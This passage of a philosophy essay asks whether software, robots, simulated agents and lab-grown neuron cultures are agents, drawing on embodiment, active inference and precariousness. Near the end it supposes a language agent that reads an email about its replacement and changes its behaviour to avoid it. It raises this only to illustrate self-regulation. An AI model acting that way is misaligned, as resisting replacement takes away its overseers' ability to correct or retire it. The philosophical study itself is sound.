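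How strict this version is depends on what the model has to cover. MuZero has a model of how a game responds to its moves, so on a loose reading it is embodied. On a stricter reading, the model has to include direct and systematic effects, as when turning one's head shifts the whole view. In Go, what a player sees next always depends on the opponent's reply as well. Adaptive Agent probably fits the stricter reading better than MuZero, because each time it turns, its view of the virtual world shifts in a regular way. But someone would have to look inside the program to find out whether it predicts those shifts or has only learned which movements lead to reward.

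*Position Paper* (2024) proposes a design for AI agents that combine language, sensory input and a record of past actions, but it does not address this difference. It states that the design fulfils the principle of embodiment because the system learns from the relationship between its actions and their outcomes. A program can learn from that relationship without predicting any input. In Q-learning, for example, it may learn only that turning left in a certain state is worth 9 points, and not what it will see after the turn.

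*Small steps for mankind*, a study that simulates the growth of culture among communicating agents, goes further and argues that its agents are embodied despite lacking a physical body, because active inference itself implies embodiment. One of its conditions for embodiment is a perceptual system that gathers information from the surroundings. By that standard, the system in the T-maze may well be embodied too, and the word no longer distinguishes much between an animal and a short program.

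*From cacophony to hierarchy* proposes, more usefully, that a system that has mastered the relations between its actions and its inputs should anticipate how its actions will change what it senses, and be surprised when the result is different. One could test the repair agent for this by sometimes returning a false result, such as a file in which the agent's edit has landed on the wrong line. If the model gave the false result a much lower probability than the true one, and then investigated, that would be evidence that it had learned what its commands do.

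In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston argue that a creature needs more than a model of inputs and outputs. Its model of the world must include the internal state of its body, the body's position and movement, and the sensed results of that movement. They call models of the body and the self central to agency, because it matters to an agent that an action is its own. Such a model also includes what is good or bad for the creature. The repair agent has little internal bodily state to model, except perhaps how full its context window is.

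But "central" need not mean "necessary". Pezzulo and colleagues also recommend learning by interaction for systems without bodies. They give the example of a digital sports coach that learns which advice helps athletes by predicting their performance and checking the results. The coach would have to distinguish the effect of its advice from that of, say, new running shoes. It would therefore need the ability in premise 1, even though its designers don't regard it as embodied.

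Miller herself requires an agent to have a *sense* of embodiment. She considers a person whose brain receives all its signals from a digital world. This person isn't embodied, since nothing physical responds to their commands, but their experience is the same as if they were, so Miller thinks they could still be an agent. She argues that a vivid dream is different because the dreamer's own brain generates both the dream world and the actions in it.

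She states the requirement in two ways, and software can meet one without meeting the other. In the first version, an agent must be able to interact with a world outside itself, which the repair agent does. In the second, an agent must *believe* that it is an embodied creature. The repair agent may well represent itself as a program with access to some files, which is accurate, and it would be strange if a false belief about this made it an agent. A chatbot told to play a ship's captain will describe its hands on the wheel, but that doesn't seem to make it an agent either. The first version is more plausible, but it requires only a closed loop with an outside world, which doesn't have much to do with bodies.

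Miller also treats agency as a matter of degree, depending on how much a system can sense, how well it predicts the results of its actions and how much it controls, so she counts some existing AI models as low-level agents. A physical body expands what a system can do and find out. Pezzulo and colleagues describe this range in terms of *affordances*, the possibilities for action that a particular body has in a particular place. A monkey can climb a branch that a cow can't, and can walk out along it to bring fruit within reach. Software can also extend its options, for instance by installing a program that opens a new type of file, but it can't gain the physical ability to pick fruit this way.

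### Language models in robots

Robots run by language models are the obvious place to check whether a body turns software into an agent. Developers now build *vision-language-action models*, which combine images, language and information about movement to control a robot. Pezzulo and colleagues use the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" to show what such a system needs besides language. The robot must work out where the cup is, whether the cup is within reach, how to grip it without breaking it and what would happen if it broke.

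Robots are still much worse at physical tasks than language models are at text. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) discusses the 2025 finals of RoboCup, an international robot football competition, where humanoid robots played without human control. De Vries thinks a team of human toddlers would probably beat the champions, while systems based on language models match or exceed experts at processing documents and developing code. The comparison with toddlers is untested, and de Vries is arguing for a different way of building robots, but the gap he describes is large enough that it would remain even if he somewhat exaggerates it.

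Part of the explanation is that the physical world keeps changing while an agent decides what to do. A robot that takes two seconds to decide how to kick a rolling football will kick at the place where the ball used to be, whereas a faulty program stays the same while a model computes its next edit. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston also mention friction, wear and the delay between a command and the motor's response, none of which affects a text file.

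These failures are evidence about skill, which is a poor guide to agency. The toddlers are agents even when they miss the ball, and a machine that welds the same joint ten thousand times without a fault may be no more of an agent than a thermostat. Success rates also depend on the surroundings. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston suggest that people may end up redesigning homes, factories and roads to suit what robots can do. A robot would then succeed more often, but the redesign could hardly make it more of an agent.

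According to UCLA Health, researchers at UCLA similarly argue that existing AI benchmarks measure almost only outward performance, such as whether a system can cross a room or identify an object. They want tests of "internal embodiment", which would show whether a system can monitor its own internal states and stay stable when something disrupts them. These states could track uncertainty or processing load, for example, and need not copy human biology. Such tests would come closer to what Pezzulo, Parr and Friston have in mind, but a laptop that slows down when its processor overheats would already pass a crude version of them.

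The adaptation test is more directly about agency. Suppose one robot fetches the right cup in nine trials out of ten and another in only four. An engineer then swaps the wires to the left and right wheels, so that each robot turns the wrong way. The first robot drives into the wall on every later trial. The second does so a few times, then starts giving the opposite commands and gets back to four out of ten. The first robot was more successful before the swap, but the second gives better evidence of agency because it changed its commands when their effects changed.

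That result still wouldn't show that the robot's body was responsible. One would also have to test the same language model outside the robot, with redirected file edits. If it adapted there too, it didn't need the wheels in order to adapt, though they gave it something new to control and new ways to fail.

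## Whether the world must be real

An engineer could also swap a virtual robot's wheels in a simulator, where it then drives into a virtual wall. If the software starts giving the opposite commands, it has adapted to a change in what its outputs do, just as it might in a laboratory. One could object that the software hasn't really done anything, because there was no physical wall.

### The argument from the blanket

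Markov blankets supply a neat argument that the missing wall makes no difference:

1. Whether a system is an agent depends only on its internal states, its blanket states and how they change.
2. Given the blanket states, the inside is independent of whatever lies beyond them.
3. A simulation can supply the same blanket states as a real environment.
4. So it makes no difference to a system's agency whether its environment is real.

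The argument depends mostly on premise 1, which isn't part of the mathematics. Bruineberg and colleagues raise the same objection to many arguments that start from Markov blankets.

Premise 2 is meant to guarantee that the inside will behave the same way in the simulation, so it must be a claim about causes. The formula for a blanket describes what an observer can predict, but replacing the world with a simulation is an intervention on the outside. Biehl and colleagues' leaky system has a perfect blanket at any given moment, but changing its outside still changes its inside. The argument therefore works only for systems whose blanket is also a causal boundary.

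Premise 3 requires more than a copy of the right inputs. Suppose that a storm covers the open sea but not the harbour, and that a boat's sensor is right 90% of the time. The chance that the program steering the boat gets a "storm" reading depends on where the readings come from:

| Source of the readings | The boat stays at sea | The boat goes to the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The real sea | 0.9 | 0.1 |
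| A good simulator | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A recording made at sea | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A program that never left the open sea couldn't tell the three apart. But the recording goes on reporting a storm after the boat has reached the harbour, because nothing the program does can affect it. To stand in for the world, a simulation has to match it for every course the program might steer:

P(next reading | past readings, do(commands)) is the same in both

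The argument therefore does not remove the need for feedback. If it succeeds, the closed feedback loop can run through a simulation.

Actual simulators seldom match the world this well. A virtual floor may have too little friction, so a robot that learned on it may skid on a real one. This is a serious problem for engineers, but as with the football-playing robots, a lack of skill is not evidence against agency.

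### The evil demon

Descartes imagined an evil demon that controls everything a person senses. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, Jakob Hohwy (2017) asked what such a demon would have to do if the brain works by minimizing its prediction errors. He had argued in *The self-evidencing brain* that such a brain is cut off from the causes of its sensory input, even those in the rest of the body, and has to infer them. If the demon produces the same input as real houses and trees would, the brain will infer houses and trees.

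Acting on the world doesn't rule out a deceiving demon. Hohwy discusses an example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, in which an observer is shut in a room with translucent walls. Five birds outside cast shadows on one wall, and mirrors cast a second set of shadows on another. The observer sees ten shadows and wonders whether there are ten birds. If the observer could scare the birds and both sets of shadows scattered together, that would be evidence of a common cause, but that cause could also be a demon producing all the shadows.

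Action does constrain the demon, though. When a person decides to raise an arm, the brain predicts the feeling of the arm going up, and the demon has to supply that feeling. If it doesn't, the brain's prediction errors grow, and according to the free energy principle, a system whose errors keep growing won't survive. The person's actions therefore drive the demon as much as the demon's signals drive the person, which Hohwy compares to the way Huygens's two pendulum clocks influenced each other.

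Hohwy concludes that the demon's victim must be right about something. The victim's model describes an "arm" as something that goes up when friends are near and gets harder to lift when the victim is tired. Something in the demon's world must behave that way, even if it is only part of the demon's machinery. He is writing about knowledge, but his conclusion also supports the argument about agency, because the victim can learn about reliable effects and use them.

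Hohwy sets aside a case that is a problem for premise 1. A "lucky demon" has no access to the victim's commands but happens to guess the right input every time. The victim's internal and blanket states then have exactly the same history as an ordinary person's, although none of the victim's outputs affects anything. If agency depended only on that history, the victim would be as much an agent as anyone else, and the argument would imply that agency requires neither feedback nor a real world.

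Premise 1 avoids this if "how they change" covers what *would* have happened had the outputs been different. If the victim had kept the arm down, the lucky demon would still have sent the feeling of a raised arm. On this reading, the lucky demon's victim differs from an ordinary person, while the victim of Hohwy's responsive demon does not. It is also the reading that fits the adaptation test.

### Moving the boundary

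The argument assumes that each system has only one Markov blanket. In *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, Andy Clark replies to Hohwy that people have many blankets and keep changing them. Spectacles help set the limits of what a person can sense while worn, but once mislaid, they are another object to find. A caterpillar loses most of its ways of feeding and moving when it becomes a butterfly, yet the same life continues. In *Multiscale integration*, Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that a system can be statistically separate from its surroundings and still be closely coupled to them, and that the relevant boundary depends partly on what one wants to explain.

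The boundary between an agent and its world determines what a simulation has to replace. Clark's best-known example is Otto, a man with a poor memory who looks up addresses in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook's entries can count among Otto's beliefs. If Otto has always lived in a simulated world, his notebook is part of the simulation. If the notebook is also part of Otto, the simulation is not wholly outside him.

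One could still apply the argument to Otto's brain alone, with the notebook outside the boundary. Applying it to Otto and his notebook together requires the extra claim that a virtual notebook can do the job of a paper one. Clark accepts this claim. He points out that a being in a simulated world could still count on its fingers and put sticky notes on its office walls, and he thinks it doesn't matter whether software ultimately produces the fingers and the notes. That seems right for notebooks, which only have to preserve what someone wrote in them, but it would be wrong for a pacemaker that had to regulate a real heart.

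Clark's point therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it has to be made separately for each boundary. For the repair agent, the best candidate was the model with its tools and memory. A tester can simulate that system's world by replacing the user's files and the internet, but replacing the agent's notes would change the agent itself.

### What a vat would have to do

Modern versions of the demon story use a brain floating in a vat, with a computer supplying its sensations. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, examined what it would take to build one:

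- *Supplies.* The parts of a brain that are working hard need extra blood, so the vat needs a circulation that responds to each region, along with pumps and a way to replace oxygen and glucose.
- *Control.* Much of a brain's activity starts within the brain, so nobody outside can schedule what it will need. The brain has to regulate the vat, much as it regulates a body.
- *Sensations.* The signals in the optic nerve have to change with every eye movement that the brain commands. Thompson and Cosmelli agree with Dennett that no computer could calculate all these signals or store them in advance, and they infer that the brain would probably need real sensory and motor equipment. The stimulation also must not upset the chemical balance that keeps the brain alive.

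They conclude that a working vat would be a substitute body, and that the brain inside it would be part of "an embodied agent in the world". They are arguing against the view that consciousness depends on the brain alone, so they don't offer this as a theory of agency. But if they are right, premise 3 is doubtful, because anything able to supply a brain's blanket states would be a body in a real world.

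The points about supplies and control show that premise 3, as stated, is false for living things. Some of what crosses an organism's boundary is matter, and simulated glucose can't feed a neuron. A simulation can supply only the part of the blanket that carries information.

The point about sensations is weaker. A simulated eye in a simulated street could also respond to the brain's commands, and the objection that no computer is fast enough concerns what engineers can build. The brain also does not need a perfect copy of an ordinary street to act in a virtual one, since people already find their way around crude video games.

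Hohwy replies that something outside the brain must keep it alive, but that a demon could do this and still deceive the brain about everything else. This seems right for agency. A patient on a heart-lung machine could use a headset and controllers to prune roses in a virtual garden. The patient needs the machine to be real, but not the roses. Software likewise needs real electricity whether it edits a company's accounts or plays Minecraft.

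### Neurons connected to a game

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) built something like a very small brain in a vat, which they called DishBrain. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* describes how they grew layers of neurons on chips covered with electrodes and connected them to a simulated version of *Pong*, the arcade game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Some of the neurons came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells.

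The loop worked like this:

1. Eight electrodes stimulated one area of the culture. Which electrodes fired, and how fast (between 4 and 40 times a second), depended on where the ball was.
2. Software recorded the activity of two other areas. Activity in one moved the paddle up, and activity in the other moved it down.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes fired together for a tenth of a second, in the same way every time.
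4. When it missed, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball set off again in a random direction.

The design came from active inference, and Friston co-wrote the paper. If neurons tend to avoid input they can't predict, they should gradually come to hit the ball, although no pulse is a reward in the ordinary sense.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen, over 399 sessions. The controls were chips with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the game, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. Only the cultures that received information about the game got better, and in the later period their rallies were longer, on average, than those of any control. In a separate check, kidney cells, which don't produce electrical signals as neurons do, showed no learning.

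The average gain in rally length was 10.44 times its standard error for the human neurons and 6.15 times for the mouse neurons. Over the 138 human sessions, the average gain was therefore about 0.9 standard deviations of the gains (10.44 / √138), which is usually considered a large effect. But there are reasons for caution. The 138 sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they weren't independent trials. The human neurons also started out worse than the empty chips, so part of their gain was recovery from a bad start. And when Kagan and colleagues counted only rallies of more than three hits, the human neurons finished clearly ahead of the random paddle but not of the other two controls.

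A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss:

| Condition | After a miss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Unpredictable stimulation, then a restart in a random direction | Rallies grew longer during a session |
| Silent | No stimulation for the same length of time, then a restart in a random direction | No significant growth, but longer rallies than with no feedback |
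| No feedback | The ball bounced and carried on as if the paddle had hit it | No growth |

All three groups continued to receive the ball's position during play. In the third group, moving the paddle didn't affect what a culture received next, and the cultures didn't improve. This is good evidence that the loop mattered, but it isn't conclusive, because the groups also received different amounts and kinds of stimulation. A stricter test would record the pulses one culture received during play and give exactly the same pulses to a second. Like the kitten in the gondola, the second culture would receive the same stimulation without controlling it. Kagan and colleagues list stimulation unconnected to the culture's behaviour as a subject for later work.

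The design worked, but the results only partly supported the theory behind it. Kagan and colleagues used disorder in the neurons' firing as a rough measure of surprise. As they had predicted, this disorder rose after a miss. But it rose even more after silence than after unpredictable stimulation, although silence produced less learning. They describe the findings as supportive but not conclusive. The cultures also seemed to relearn the game in each session. Kagan and colleagues attribute this to the use of cortical cells, which are not specialized for long-term memory.

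The cultures had access to the game only through the electrodes, which matters for premise 3. As Scientific American reported, they responded to electrical signals and not to anything on a screen. If someone replaced the simulation with a real ball, a camera and a motorised paddle, and software turned the camera's pictures into the same pulses, the neurons could not detect the change. The experiment did not test this, but its results do show that living cells can adapt to the effects of their own activity when those effects occur in a simulation. Kagan and colleagues call the cultures "embodied" on this basis, meaning only that the cultures had an inside, an outside and feedback between them.

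Whether the cultures are agents is a separate question. They changed their activity in response to its consequences, which on Butlin's view counts towards their being agents. But the designers decided which activity moved the paddle and what would follow a miss. A better test would be to swap the "up" and "down" areas once a culture had improved, and see whether it improved again.

### The dispute over "sentience"

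Most of the controversy was about the word "sentience" in the paper's title. Kagan and colleagues said the cultures would meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people would take the word to mean the capacity to feel something, such as pain, and the experiment didn't test for that.

Thirty scientists signed a reply, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), which described a widespread negative reaction among researchers alongside the enthusiastic press coverage. In comments published by the Science Media Centre (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones called the work "super cool" but said the dishes showed simple circuit responses, as expected from the way networks of neurons learn.

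The critics seem right about the word "sentience." By Kagan and colleagues' definition, an ordinary program that learns to play *Pong* from its results would seem to be sentient too. The definition describes something close to what several theories require for agency, but calling it sentience suggests that the experiment found evidence of feeling. The choice of word also matters ethically, since people may owe something to a dish of cells that can suffer. *Playing Brains*, a later paper, is about the ethical challenges of DishBrain. Other researchers have since proposed looking for learning in brain organoids, small three-dimensional clusters of neural tissue grown from stem cells, and the same ambiguity could easily arise there.

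### Simulated storms

The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. By the same reasoning, someone might say that a program in a simulated world performs only simulated actions.

But a simulation of something is sometimes also a real instance of it. A simulated storm contains no water, while a computer that simulates a person adding 2 and 3 still has to add them. Actions differ in the same way. Watering a virtual garden doesn't water a real one, but a chess move made on a screen is a move in an actual game of chess. Searle's point therefore shows that an agent in a simulation can't do certain things, but not that it can't do anything.

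What is being simulated also matters. In the *Pong* experiment, the neurons were real and only the game was simulated. When a language model controls a character in Minecraft, the character is virtual, but the computer really does calculate the model's outputs, and those outputs change the numbers the game stores. An observer could confirm this by changing an output and checking the computer's memory.

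Chalmers goes further and argues that the things in a simulated world can be perfectly real. Clark, who has also made this argument, summarises it as the claim that being real does not depend on any particular underlying physics. If people learned that their universe ran on a computer, they would still have arms and legs, and would have discovered what they are made of.

This is most convincing for someone who has always lived in the simulation, whose word "arm" has never referred to anything else. It is less convincing for a person who puts on a headset and sees a virtual cup, since they already know what cups are and that this one can't hold coffee. A theory of agency can leave open whether the virtual cup is a cup. Searle and Chalmers can both accept that something changes in the computer when the person reaches for it, and that the person can learn what their movements will do.

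The belief-and-desire view of action also requires the system in the simulation to have beliefs, which is a further difficulty. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) mention philosophers who think that the beliefs of a brain in a vat are about its artificial environment, and others who think that it has no real beliefs at all. The brain can act on its beliefs as anyone else does if the first view is right, but not if the second is. The second view is hard to accept in the case of someone whose brain was put in the vat last night and who is now planning what to eat.

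Whether a system's effects are simulated or real often depends on a single connection. Cosmelli and Thompson recall a story by Dennett in which he looks at his own brain in a vat while it controls his body remotely. If a technician switched the link from the body to a good simulation of one, Dennett would still be trying to move things in the laboratory but would no longer succeed.

Language agents are in the same position. Suppose developers want to know whether an agent can break into a company's computers, so they build an imitation company on isolated machines. Someone then connects the machines to the internet by mistake, and the agent's commands reach a real company with a similar address. The text in the agent's context and the commands it issues could be exactly the same as in the isolated test. The mistake would matter to the company, which would lose real records. But if the system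 was only a mechanism before the machines were connected, it is hard to see how the connection could have made it an agent.

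## Consequences for the system itself

In the example of the imitation company, the mistaken connection cost a real company its records, but it cost the language agent nothing. Enactivists see this as a basic difference between software and living things. In their view, action has a point only for a precarious system, which must keep acting in order to exist. The argument goes roughly like this:

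1. An action can succeed or fail.
2. When a system acts, the standard of success comes from the system itself, not from a designer or an observer.
3. A system has a standard of its own only if its existence depends on what it does.
4. So only a precarious system acts.

In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) apply this reasoning to chatbots. They follow Barandiaran and Almendros's case against language models in denying that a chatbot exists "for itself", an idea that goes back to the philosopher Hans Jonas. They accept that a chatbot's text has the structure of purposeful speech. On their view, a chatbot can produce a good apology without anyone having apologised.

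Bare existence is a crude standard, because a starving animal exists just as much as a well-fed one. Di Paolo's (2005) notion of *adaptivity* allows for degrees. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) explains that an adaptive system distinguishes changes that bring it closer to the limit of what it can survive from those that take it further away, and reverses the dangerous ones before reaching that limit. For example, if a cell dies when its energy store reaches 0 units, responding only to an empty store would be too late. A cell that responds as its store falls from 50 units to 40 and then to 30 can still find food before three more drops of the same size kill it.

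A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when the battery runs low behaves similarly. But a flat battery doesn't destroy the vacuum, and someone can recharge it a year later. Enactivists therefore require precariousness as well as adaptivity.

They also accept that people act for many reasons besides survival. Kiverstein and colleagues discuss habits such as smoking, which are themselves precarious because they fade without practice. A habit also sets its own standard for what counts as going badly. A smoker without a lighter is in difficulty by that standard, even though smoking is harmful. Di Paolo suggested building robots that acquire habits, which would be much easier than building robots that produce their own parts.

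This makes the theory more realistic about people, but it weakens premise 3. If habits can supply the standard, the habit is at risk, not the system that has it. A robot could then have standards of its own even if nothing threatened the robot.

### Can free energy supply the standard?

Kiverstein and colleagues hope to express these standards mathematically, using the free energy principle. An organism's free energy rises when the organism strays from the states typical of its kind, so the rate at which free energy changes could measure how well or badly the organism is doing.

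Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of a simulated bacterium built by Tschantz and colleagues. It chooses between running straight ahead and tumbling, which changes its direction. It tumbles while it can learn from doing so, and runs when it expects to find food. Kiverstein and colleagues consider this a minimal form of agency because the simulated bacterium uses changes in free energy as feedback to adjust its behaviour.

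The simulation shows that a system can regulate its behaviour this way, but not where the standard comes from. If the programmers had made the simulated bacterium expect acid instead of sugar, it would swim into the acid, its free energy would fall, and by this measure it would be doing well. A real bacterium with that expectation would die. Natural selection removes such bacteria, which is why organisms expect roughly what keeps them alive, whereas the simulated bacterium expects sugar only because the programmers chose it. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that the example doesn't model biological self-maintenance.

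They suggest that a system could maintain itself if each of its parts had its own Markov blanket. The parts would sustain each other, with the active states of one keeping the sensory states of another within the range it needs. They present this idea informally and leave the mathematical models to future work. The arrangement would give the system something to lose, which the simulated bacterium lacks, but the condition may be too easy to satisfy. For example, a generator and the cooling pump it powers each fail if the other does.

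Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, doubt that the free energy principle suits living things. It assumes that a system settles into a steady state, meaning that the probability of finding it in any given condition stops changing. A coin tossed repeatedly fits this assumption because its chance of landing heads stays the same. Organisms, however, change as they develop and learn. An embryo passes through each stage once, and someone who learns to use a tool gains new ways to act and to fail. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that even the list of variables needed to describe an organism can change. They don't claim to have proved that no future version of the principle could account for such changes.

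Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the steady state is an idealisation, and that a real system can depart from it for a time and still conform to it on average. They add that an agent that explores will keep moving between temporary patterns of activity, so its past will affect what it does. But an idealisation is harmless when what it omits is irrelevant, and this one omits history, which Kiverstein and colleagues themselves regard as a source of meaning for an organism. They also say that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built models showing the two ideas working together.

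The philosopher Kathryn Nave makes a related objection in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). According to Penguin Random House's description, she criticises the idea that a living system survives by keeping to the same "most likely" pattern of activity. According to New Books Network's summary, she finds the framework inadequate because organisms are inherently unstable, not merely complex. She holds that the chemistry and energy needs of metabolism are essential to understanding what organisms do. In earlier work that Kiverstein and colleagues discuss, she argued that because an organism replaces its material almost constantly, one has to know how it is organised before drawing a blanket around it.

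Nave points out that a cell must work even to stay as it is, whereas a stored program stays unchanged if nobody touches it. However, this instability can't be enough for agency, because a hurricane also has to keep taking in energy to exist, and it isn't an agent.

### What knowledge is worth to a system

A hurricane differs from an animal in that it doesn't need to know anything about where it is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, turned this difference into a measure. They compare a system's *viability*, or how well placed it is to go on existing, with what its viability would have been had someone scrambled the relation between the system and its surroundings:

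value of information = viability − viability after scrambling

They give three examples. Moving rocks at random between fields makes almost no difference to how many have crumbled a year later. A hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air will be in much the same condition after an hour. But birds that have hidden food and remember where will be more likely to die within the year if someone moves them to unfamiliar places. The birds' knowledge therefore has high value for them, while any correlations that rocks and hurricanes have with their surroundings have almost none.

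A simplified case shows how the calculation works. Food is equally likely to be on a cell's left or right. The cell survives with probability 0.9 if it moves towards the food and 0.1 if it moves away. Its receptor indicates the correct side 90% of the time, and the cell follows the receptor:

P(survival) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Scrambling the receptor makes it right only half the time:

P(survival) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

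The receptor's information is therefore worth 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. The value can also be negative. A mutant cell that always moved away from the side its receptor indicated would survive with probability 0.18, so scrambling its receptor would help it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also separate "meaningful" from "meaningless" bits by asking how much information one could scramble without reducing viability. The cell's receptor carries about 0.53 bits of information on the food's location, and the cell needs all of it. If the cell also had a pigment that recorded whether it was day or night but didn't affect survival, the pigment would add one meaningless bit. Only about 35% of the cell's information (0.53 of 1.53 bits) would then help keep it alive.

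Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves measure viability by the negative of *entropy*, or how widely a system's possible states are spread, rather than by the probability of survival. Suppose a living cell is equally likely to be in any of 16 states, and a dead one, having fallen apart, in any of 65,536. The entropy is then about 6.8 bits with the receptor working and 11 bits with it scrambled, so the information is worth about 4.2 bits. This measure needs no biological definition of life, so they can apply it to any physical system. But order isn't the same as life, since a bird's skeleton can stay orderly in a museum for centuries. They allow other measures of viability, but someone then has to choose one.

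The approach is attractive mainly because nobody has to assign the system a goal. The cell's information helps keep the cell in existence whatever anyone wants, whereas information about tomorrow's share prices is valuable to a trader only if the trader wants money. Unlike Butlin's account of agency, the measure also does not depend on how the system came about.

A positive value isn't enough to make something an agent. Scrambling the temperature sensor that controls a laptop's fan may cause the processor to overheat and fail, so the sensor's information helps keep the laptop in existence. The result also depends on the system and time period chosen. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing those that maximize the measured information, which might identify agents automatically but would presumably identify some laptops as agents too.

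### Being withdrawn for poor performance

How much a chatbot's knowledge helps to keep it running depends heavily on the period considered. If someone replaced everything it has learned about the world with equally detailed information about an imaginary one, its answers would become useless. The program would still be running normally an hour later, though, so over that hour its knowledge does nothing to keep it running.

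The company might withdraw the chatbot within a year. If the chatbot has a 0.9 chance of still being in service with its knowledge intact and a 0.2 chance without that knowledge (both figures are invented), the value is the difference, 0.7, which is more than twice the cell's. If staying in service counts as staying in existence, the chatbot appears to have more at stake than the cell.

A printed railway timetable also contains information that helps to preserve it, since people keep an accurate timetable and throw away one whose times are wrong. Yet nobody thinks the timetable is an agent. It does nothing to avoid being thrown away, whereas an adaptive system detects that its situation is getting worse and changes what it does.

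A chatbot's answers don't normally depend on whether they make its withdrawal from service more or less likely. Past withdrawals may have influenced which models developers built next, but that is more like selection among cells than anything an individual cell does. A language agent might come closer to what a cell does. If it read an email about plans to replace it and changed how it worked to prevent this, it would be regulating its own chance of continuing to operate.

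Even so, the withdrawal would be an odd kind of death, because the company could keep the model's parameters on a disk and restart it later. The model's dependence on people is a weaker objection, since a dairy cow also depends on a farmer. If the farmer slaughters cows that give little milk, a low yield threatens the cow's life, but the cow doesn't eat to meet the farmer's target. The threat of slaughter gives the cow a way to fail by the farmer's standard, but it has standards of its own only because it gets hungry.

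### Machines with needs

Some researchers have tried to give machines something like hunger. In one simulation from *Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024), an agent had to keep its energy near a target by choosing when to eat, play or explore. It learned how its actions changed its condition, and it divided its choices almost evenly among the three activities. Over ten runs of 300 steps, it stayed viable 68% of the time on average, with its energy about 11% above the target. The agent could regulate a variable moderately well, but these results don't establish whether that variable amounted to a need.

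*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) makes much stronger claims about a virtual agent with three competing needs. One program simulates the agent's body and surroundings. The agent sends actions to that program and receives only limited observations back, so it has to infer the state of its own body. It decides which need is most pressing, given the opportunities around it, and then chooses the actions with the lowest expected free energy.

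The design keeps the needs separate instead of adding them up. Suppose the agent dies when any need reaches 10. An agent with needs of 9, 1 and 1 has a lower total (11) than one with needs of 5, 5 and 5 (15), yet it is much closer to death. An agent that tracked only the total could starve while that total fell.

Solms and colleagues propose to test the agent for *hedonic place preference*. Zebrafish return to places where experimenters gave them drugs with no nutritional value, which many scientists take as evidence that the fish enjoyed them. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would likewise return to a place where it received signals that used to mean its needs were being met, even if they were now false.

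They report no experiment, and they concede that the behaviour alone would prove little, because an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor could behave the same way. They base their case on the mechanism, arguing that a system that is uncertain about its own needs and acts to reduce this uncertainty may plausibly feel something. They answer the objection that the false signals would merely hijack a programmed reward by saying that human addiction could be described that way too. This is a fair answer to the claim that a programmed system can't feel, but it gives no evidence that this system feels anything.

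Solms and colleagues also claim that the agent is "genuinely agentic", unlike a language model, because a mistaken inference about its needs takes it closer to its own "oblivion". The designers chose those needs, but that shouldn't disqualify the agent, because people didn't choose their needs either but got them from natural selection. A more serious problem is that this oblivion is unlike death. They note that the program runs in the same way every time someone starts it, but an organism that has died can't be restarted.

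### A simulated agent that can die

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, tried to build a simulated agent whose words affect how long it lives. It begins with 350 units of health, which can only fall, and its life ends at zero. In each encounter, a scripted partner makes a request, worded either politely or as a transaction. The agent can do one of four things:

- refuse silently, at no cost;
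- refuse and plead for protection, at a base cost of 0.25;
- answer and plead for protection, at a base cost of 1.75;
- answer and propose protection as a fair exchange, also at 1.75.

The agent suffers another 4 units of base damage from ageing unless the partner then protects it. All damage increases as health falls, up to twice the base amount, with some random variation.

Suppose the agent is in full health and expects protection with probability 0.8 if it answers and pleads, and 0.3 if it refuses and pleads. (These probabilities are invented, and the calculations leave out the random variation.) On average, it will lose 1.75 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.55 units if it answers and pleads, 0.25 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.05 if it refuses and pleads, and 4 if it stays silent, so it answers. The agent learns the probabilities from experience, but its designers supplied the rules for how its body declines. It isn't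 a language model, and a separate component turns its choice into fixed text.

Chen and Chen raised some agents among partners who tended to protect them if they answered a polite request by pleading and a transactional request by proposing an exchange. Other agents had partners with the opposite preferences. After 60 encounters, the two groups had learned opposite habits, which they also applied to new requests from unfamiliar partners. These habits largely disappeared when Chen and Chen shuffled the records of which wording had gone with which outcome. The agents' own strategy added about 1.5 encounters to a remaining life of about 27, compared with a strategy that ignored the request's wording and the partner's identity.

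To find out what mortality contributed, the researchers copied each experienced agent into three conditions. In the first, damage accumulated until the agent died. In the second, the agent suffered damage, but the program restored its health before the next encounter. In the third, its health never changed.

| Effect of choosing the right words | Damage accumulates | Health restored each time | Health never changes |
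|---|---|---|---|
| Protection becomes more likely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent suffers less damage in that encounter | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent is healthier at the next encounter | Yes | No | No |

In all three conditions, choosing the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 0.3. In the second condition, its effect on health at the next encounter was exactly zero. Chen and Chen conclude that precariousness contributes separately by connecting what the agent says to its future. But the effect is zero by design, because restoring an agent's health removes any difference in health.

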